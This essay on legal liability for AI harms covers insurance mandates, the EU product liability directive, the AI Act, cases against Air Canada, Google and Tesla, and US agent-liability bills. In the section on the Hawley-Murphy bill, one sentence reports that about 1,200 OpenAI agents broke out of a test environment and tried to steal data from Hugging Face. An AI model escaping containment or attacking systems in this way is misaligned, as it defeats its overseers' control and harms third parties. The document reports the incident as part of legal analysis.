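A government could require any company that deploys a risky AI product to buy liability insurance. The best argument for this is that an insurer with its own money at stake will charge careless customers more. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% when one American state closed its public clean-up fund and tank owners had to turn to private insurers.

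Insurance can also make people less careful. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) examined American car insurance laws from 1970 to 1998 and found that wider insurance led to more traffic deaths. The effect of insurance probably depends on what insurers can observe. An insurer can easily check the age and construction of a fuel tank but rarely knows how someone drives. Similarly, a prescription assistant that keeps good records is easier to inspect and price than a general-purpose model with thousands of uses.

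A requirement to buy insurance also works only if someone will sell it. Nuclear law deals with this by requiring as much private cover as insurers offer and adding a shared fund. A government that simply required $1bn of cover from every AI deployer today would force most of them to close.

Minimum capital rules have the same weakness. Suppose the firm with $10m in assets creates $15m of gains and $10m of expected harm a year. Society is better off with the firm in business, but the firm could never put aside $1bn. A rule requiring $50m would keep more firms open, but a firm that held that amount would still expect to pay only $0.5m of the $10m in expected harm.

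Even a rich developer is judgment-proof for the largest disasters, meaning it could not pay the full damages. A developer with $2bn and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100bn of harm expects to pay $2m a year instead of $100m. Gabriel Weil has proposed charging extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If such an accident happened once every five years on average, extra damages of $490m each time would make up the missing $98m a year. But a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

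### Parent companies and investors

Company law normally limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, even when the shareholder is a parent company. Courts make exceptions mainly when owners have abused the company's separate legal status. Akey and Appel's findings on pollution are a good reason to make it easier to hold a parent company liable for a risky subsidiary it controls, because the parent can order the subsidiary to be safer.

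Hansmann and Kraakman went much further in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), arguing that shareholders should pay whatever a company can't pay its victims, in proportion to their shares. If the firm with $10m caused $1bn of harm, someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the $990m shortfall, or $9.9m. This remedy comes closest to matching liability to gains, because shareholders divide profits in the same proportions. California had a version of this rule for company debts until 1931.

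Collecting from thousands of shareholders would be expensive, and shares in risky companies might end up with foreign funds that courts can't reach. The rule would also have to specify the date on which owning shares makes an investor liable. If that were the date a victim won in court, investors could sell before anyone sued. A rule based on the date of the injury would have covered the Character.AI investors whom the Google deal later bought out.

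### When the richest party pays

Joint and several liability already protects victims against a bankrupt defendant. If a court finds a software firm 90% responsible and a developer 10% responsible, and the firm has no money, the victim can collect the full damages from the developer. Without the rule, the victim could collect only the developer's 10% share.

The main objection is that lawyers will look for the richest company with any connection to the accident, so payment will no longer reflect fault. In a Florida case, a woman was hurt at Walt Disney World when her fiancé drove into the back of her vehicle on a racing ride. The jury found Disney 1% at fault, the woman 14% and her fiancé 85%. In 1987 Florida's highest court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of her $75,000 in damages, or $64,500, instead of the $750 that matched its share of the fault. A developer that expects such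 results may avoid small customers, as DuPont avoided implant makers.

Supporters reply that somebody has to bear a bankrupt party's share, and that a company partly at fault is more responsible for the accident than an injured patient who did nothing wrong. A developer, unlike a patient, can also prepare by asking a medical customer for proof of insurance before selling it access to a model.

This reply is convincing when the richer company contributed substantially to the harm, but not when its share was 1%. Some American states therefore apply joint liability only to parties whose share of the fault is above a threshold, such as half. Another compromise divides the bankrupt party's share among everyone else at fault, including the victim if the victim was partly at fault. Under that rule, if a developer was 20% at fault, a clinic 10% and a bankrupt firm 70%, the developer would pay two-thirds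 of the firm's share and the clinic one-third, and the patient would still receive the full sum.

Florida largely abolished joint and several liability for negligence in 2006. So if Garcia had won her negligence claim there and Character.AI had gone bankrupt before paying, Google would probably have owed only the share of the damages the jury assigned to it.

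## Which test courts and legislatures use

Florida now divides damages by fault, so a defendant's profits don't change its share. Most laws and rulings on AI harm ignore profit too. They hold a company liable because it made the product, controlled it or was careless, and several limit how far a contract can change who pays.

The most detailed of these laws is the EU's product liability directive (2024/2853), which will cover products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but a correction made the start a day earlier, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.

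### Who counts as a manufacturer in Europe

Under the directive, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court can consider the product's foreseeable uses and how its ability to keep learning after release affects its safety.

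The European Parliament and Council treat anyone who develops software, including the provider of an AI system, as a manufacturer.

| Party | Position under the directive | When it owes the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Manufacturer of the assistant | A defect in the assistant caused the injury |
| Model developer | Manufacturer of a component | A defect in the model made the assistant defective |
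| Company that substantially modifies the assistant and supplies the new version | Manufacturer of the modified assistant | A defect caused the injury, unless the company proves that the defect lay in a part its changes didn't affect |
| Clinics | Users | Never, though national negligence law may still apply |

The clinics gain the most from the assistant but owe nothing under the directive. Under a rule based on gains, they would have paid for 60% of the harm.

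A modification is substantial if product safety law classes it that way. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger. Retraining the assistant to calculate chemotherapy doses would probably qualify.

The modifier's defence suits machines better than AI models. If a garage replaces a car's engine and the brakes then fail, the garage can point out that it never touched the brakes. But fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the new data, so a fine-tuner would struggle to prove that a given part of the model was unaffected.

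### Control after the sale

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product came onto the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, such as an update it supplied or its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates itself or through someone else.

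If the prescription assistant works well in March but the software firm's April update makes it misread decimal points, the firm is liable for the wrong doses in May. It would also be liable if it discovered the fault and never sent a correction needed for safety.

For purposes of control, a manufacturer does not consent to connecting another company's software merely by making the connection technically possible. The software firm would not be responsible for a faulty drug database just because a clinic could connect one, but it would be if it presented the database as part of its own product.

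The directive also uses control to limit the "development risk" defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For a product the manufacturer can still update, that knowledge includes what scientists learn while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A developer that still controls its system therefore can't rely on what was known at launch if researchers have since published a way to find the fault.

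### Dividing the cost between manufacturers

If a defect in the model causes a patient in Munich to receive a wrong dose and suffer €100,000 of harm, she can collect the full sum from either the software firm or the developer, regardless of their contracts. National law then governs whether the one that pays can recover money from the other.

Germany's existing product liability act divides the cost between manufacturers mainly by how far each caused the damage. If the model misplaced the decimal point and the software firm skipped an obvious check, a court might make the developer pay €70,000 and the firm €30,000. Neither company would have to show the court its profits.

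At this stage, the companies can agree by contract on who reimburses whom. The directive's one express rule on such agreements is that a manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product cannot seek reimbursement from that company if the manufacturer waived that right by contract and the software company was small when it supplied the component. Under EU definitions, a small company has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10m, counting the companies it is linked to.

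This rule helps a start-up that supplies a car maker, but it does little for the start-ups in most AI chains, which buy their models from much larger developers. In the clinic example, the rule would not apply because the software firm is the small company and the developer supplies the component. A large developer can still ask the firm to waive its right of recourse, and national law would decide whether the waiver was valid.

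The directive addresses the problem of evidence more directly. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also require the evidence to be presented in an understandable form, which would prevent a developer from handing over millions of unsorted log entries. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

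### Harm that the directive leaves out

The directive does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under it. If the assistant corrupted a clinic's own patient database, the clinic would have to rely on its contract.

It is harder to say whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a defect in software or just wrong information. The directive treats software, but not information, as a product. An Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's highest court, applying the old rules, held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

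An AI developer could argue that a wrong dose on a screen is no different. I find this argument weak for the prescription assistant, because the software's whole purpose is to draft correct doses. The argument is stronger for a general chatbot that repeats a bad home remedy it found online. Courts will have to decide when to accept it.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped with some harms that the new rules don't cover, such as discrimination. Claims for those harms now depend on each country's law.

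### Which countries are ready

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reports that only three of the 27 had done so by August.

| Progress in August 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
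| Early steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along in the second group, and Reed Smith expected their parliaments to act in the autumn.

Delay matters because an injured person generally can't rely on a directive against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If the wording of that law leaves no room for this, the victim may have to sue the government for failing to act.

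The rules will also differ somewhat between countries. Finland will continue to reject the development risk defence, while Germany will keep it for most products. If the assistant makes a mistake that no existing test could have revealed, a Finnish patient could receive compensation and a German patient with the same injury might not. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that could lower the threshold for claimants to benefit from the presumptions about complex products, though Reed Smith notes that the directive doesn't expressly allow countries to vary it.

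### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to companies along the chain, mostly according to what each does with a model or system. It does not give injured people a right to compensation.

The developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give the businesses that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it and design it so that people can supervise it. Professional users must follow the instructions and assign competent people to supervise the system.

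A business takes over the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. For general-purpose models, European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that a fine-tuner becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Like California's proposed $10m threshold, this test can miss a company that removes a model's safeguards, because doing so can take little computing power or money.

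These duties can affect compensation indirectly. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. If the software firm ignored a duty to make the assistant's drafts easy for doctors to check, an injured patient might not need other proof of a defect.

### An airline's chatbot

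After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, over inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

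Air Canada also relied on its contract with passengers but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant terms. So the case doesn't show whether a clear clause disclaiming a chatbot's statements would protect a deployer.

The airline said it would comply with the ruling. A small-claims tribunal can't bind other courts, but Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, sees the decision as a potential precedent for holding companies to a duty of care over their chatbots. Like the Expert Group in its surgical robot example, he argues that a company shouldn't escape liability by replacing staff with software.

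The ruling left open whether Air Canada could recover the C$812 from whoever supplied the chatbot, but the sum would hardly have justified a claim.

### Google's search summaries

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

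Of the three rulings, this one comes closest to the language of the profit principle. But Google's business activity mattered because it made the summaries Google's own statements, rather than other people's words that Google had helped users find. The court did not need to know what Google earned from the summaries, because a company that lost money on them would still have been their publisher.

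The same distinction could matter in the United States, where Section 230 of a 1996 law protects internet companies from liability for what other people publish through them. An ordinary search result quotes someone else's page, but an AI summary rewrites several pages in new words, so it is harder for Google to claim that another publisher wrote the summary.

Schneier thinks the German ruling could be devastating for the feature if it holds. Tests in 2026 found mistakes in about 10% of summaries. Applying that rate to more than 5 trillion searches a year, he calculates 16,000 wrong summaries every second. The real number is lower because his estimate assumes every search produces a summary. Most mistakes harm nobody, but some are serious. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

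Google both developed the model and ran the service, so the court didn't have to divide the damages among companies in a deployment chain. The ruling offers little guidance for a newspaper that buys a model from a developer and uses it to summarise its own articles.

### A Tesla on Autopilot

*Benavides v. Tesla* divided responsibility for the harm. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, through Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

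Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's cruise control, and he admitted that he wasn't watching the road. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the system's design defective and Tesla's warnings inadequate. It put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set the victims' compensation at $129m, so Tesla's share was about $42.6m. The jury also awarded $200m in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct.

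Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jury's percentages reflect what each party did. McGee earned nothing from the journey but received two-thirds of the blame, while Tesla, which had sold him the car, received one-third. The case supports the idea that a maker and a user can each control part of a risk, but one jury's verdict on one crash doesn't suggest that makers of driver-assistance systems should generally pay a third.

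Under the EU's directive, by contrast, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured person because someone else also contributed to the accident. If a European court found that a defect in the car had helped cause the crash, the victims could collect the full $129m from the manufacturer, which would then have to pursue the driver for his $86m share. Few drivers could pay that much. Joint liability would therefore have made a larger difference to Tesla's compensation bill than most disputes over the exact percentages.

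### The American debate in autumn 2026

The Trump administration has presented liability as an alternative to new AI regulation. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

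This approach is attractive because regulators don't have to decide in advance which precautions each developer should take. Bessent's wording suggests a test based on control, since he would make the companies that create AI pay because they create it.

But existing law may not produce the result he wants. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays for damage by an AI agent or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told her that the law is also unsettled on whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

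The main federal hacking law generally requires proof of intent, and prosecutors can't easily show that anyone intended a break-in that an agent carried out by itself. Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, with nobody responsible under current law.

Ordinary negligence law has a gap too, because American courts often refuse to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss to strangers. If an AI agent shut down a bank for a day, a shopkeeper who lost sales because customers couldn't pay might have no claim, even if the developer had been careless.

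Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is more optimistic about judge-made law. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that its principles are flexible enough to handle new technology. But he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap in hacking law. Hawley announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 29 September. Two days later, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it.

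The fullest public summary is in a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the hacking law to create both criminal and civil liability, with a separate test for each party:

- **An operator**, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- **A developer** would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against hacking, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack.

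The tests are stricter for developers, who could be liable for a danger they should have discovered, while operators could be liable only for a danger they knew about. This makes sense for most agents, because a developer can test a model's hacking skills before release, and a clinic that uses the model to book appointments can't be expected to do that testing.

Roll Call describes the plan differently, as liability for "reckless" design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. The difference could matter if, for example, a developer runs the usual safety tests but carelessly misreads one result, and its agent later breaks into a hospital's computers. The developer could be liable under the first description because it failed to take reasonable care, but it might not be under Roll Call's, because recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk.

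Neither version mentions the developer's earnings. The bill would therefore cover damage an agent causes before anyone has paid to use it. 葉 describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and tried to steal data from the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI was both developer and operator, so there was no customer to share the blame.

The bill covers only hacking. It would do nothing for a patient who received a wrong dose.

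### Strict liability for developers

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a broader rule. Her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make developers responsible for harm their agents cause, even if the developers took reasonable care. When Targeted News Service carried her announcement on 7 October, the proposal was still a discussion draft, which legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill.

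In the clinic example, the developer would therefore owe patients for the last $1m of harm too, if the draft's definition of an agent included the assistant.

The software firm would have no reason to hire pharmacists unless the developer could use a right of recourse or a contract to make the firm pay for mistakes the pharmacists would have caught.

An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, tried to divide responsibility within the statute. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025. The bill would make developers liable for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies the product, so some fine-tuners would count.

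A deployer would be liable if it made unauthorised changes or misused the product. Otherwise, it could ask the court to dismiss the case against it when the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If the developer had gone bankrupt or couldn't be sued in the United States, the deployer would have to stay in the case. A software firm would therefore have a good reason to choose a developer that could pay, but once it had done so, it would still have little reason to pay for pharmacists.

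The AI LEAD Act and the Hawley-Murphy bill will both lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before the session ends in January 2027. Other proposals would rely more on direct regulation. The Great American AI Act, another discussion draft Trahan has worked on, would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The draft Senate bill that would let the government block unsafe models would also create a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan. It would override state AI laws, so its exact wording could decide whether new state liability rules survive.

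### State law

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would therefore bar Air Canada's argument about its chatbot in a California court.

The law applies equally to those who profit from an AI system and to private individuals who earn nothing from it. It doesn't create strict liability. A defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was more at fault. If the developer and the software firm both appeared in court over a wrong dose, each could blame the other but not the assistant.

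The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that warns of dangers from advanced AI, has written a model state bill for resolving such a dispute. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless somebody else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Victims could collect full damages from a developer, distributor or deployer, and each company's final share would depend on its contribution to the harm.

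The model bill would also void contracts between businesses that shift a leading developer's liability onto others. That would prevent the result in the earlier injury example, where OpenAI's terms could make a small software firm pay $40m for a fault in OpenAI's model. But like Colorado's ban on some indemnities, it could also prevent useful bargains between companies that both understand the risk.

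### Where profit still matters

None of these laws, bills or rulings divides compensation by profit. A company's commercial position still matters in a few places, most often in deciding whether a rule applies to it.

The EU's directive covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. This includes products that a company gives away in a sponsorship campaign. It also includes software supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which normally protects non-profit organisations.

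Suppose a university publishes a free model and a software firm builds it into a prescription assistant that it sells. If a defect in the model injures a patient, the European Parliament and Council would hold the firm liable, not the university. The business that brought the model to market pays, even though it didn't create the defect and may have had no practical way to find it.

This resembles the profit principle, but liability under the rule depends only on whether the activity is commercial. A start-up that loses €5m a year on its assistant is as liable as one that earns €50m. The harder cases will involve large companies that release models freely in the hope of selling cloud services or attracting customers. They may argue that the release was not commercial, and a court would have to decide how closely a release must be tied to the company's business to count as commercial.

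In *Moffatt*, the tribunal similarly found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship as service provider and consumer. It then calculated damages from what he had lost, so the airline's profit on the ticket was irrelevant.

Under the AI Act, larger companies can face larger fines. A developer that breaches its duties for a general-purpose model can be fined up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €50bn in turnover, the maximum is €1.5bn. The maximum depends on turnover, not profit, and injured people don't receive the money.

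Punitive damages come closest to making a company's gains affect what a victim receives. American juries can often consider a defendant's wealth when setting the amount. Florida normally limits punitive damages to the greater of three times the compensation or $500,000. The limit rises to the greater of four times the compensation or $2m if the defendant acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and its managers knew how dangerous the conduct was.

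A developer that knew its model was dangerous but released it to avoid losing sales could therefore pay more than one that made an honest mistake. But profit increases the award only after a court has found serious wrongdoing. A developer that earned just as much but took proper care would owe no punitive damages.
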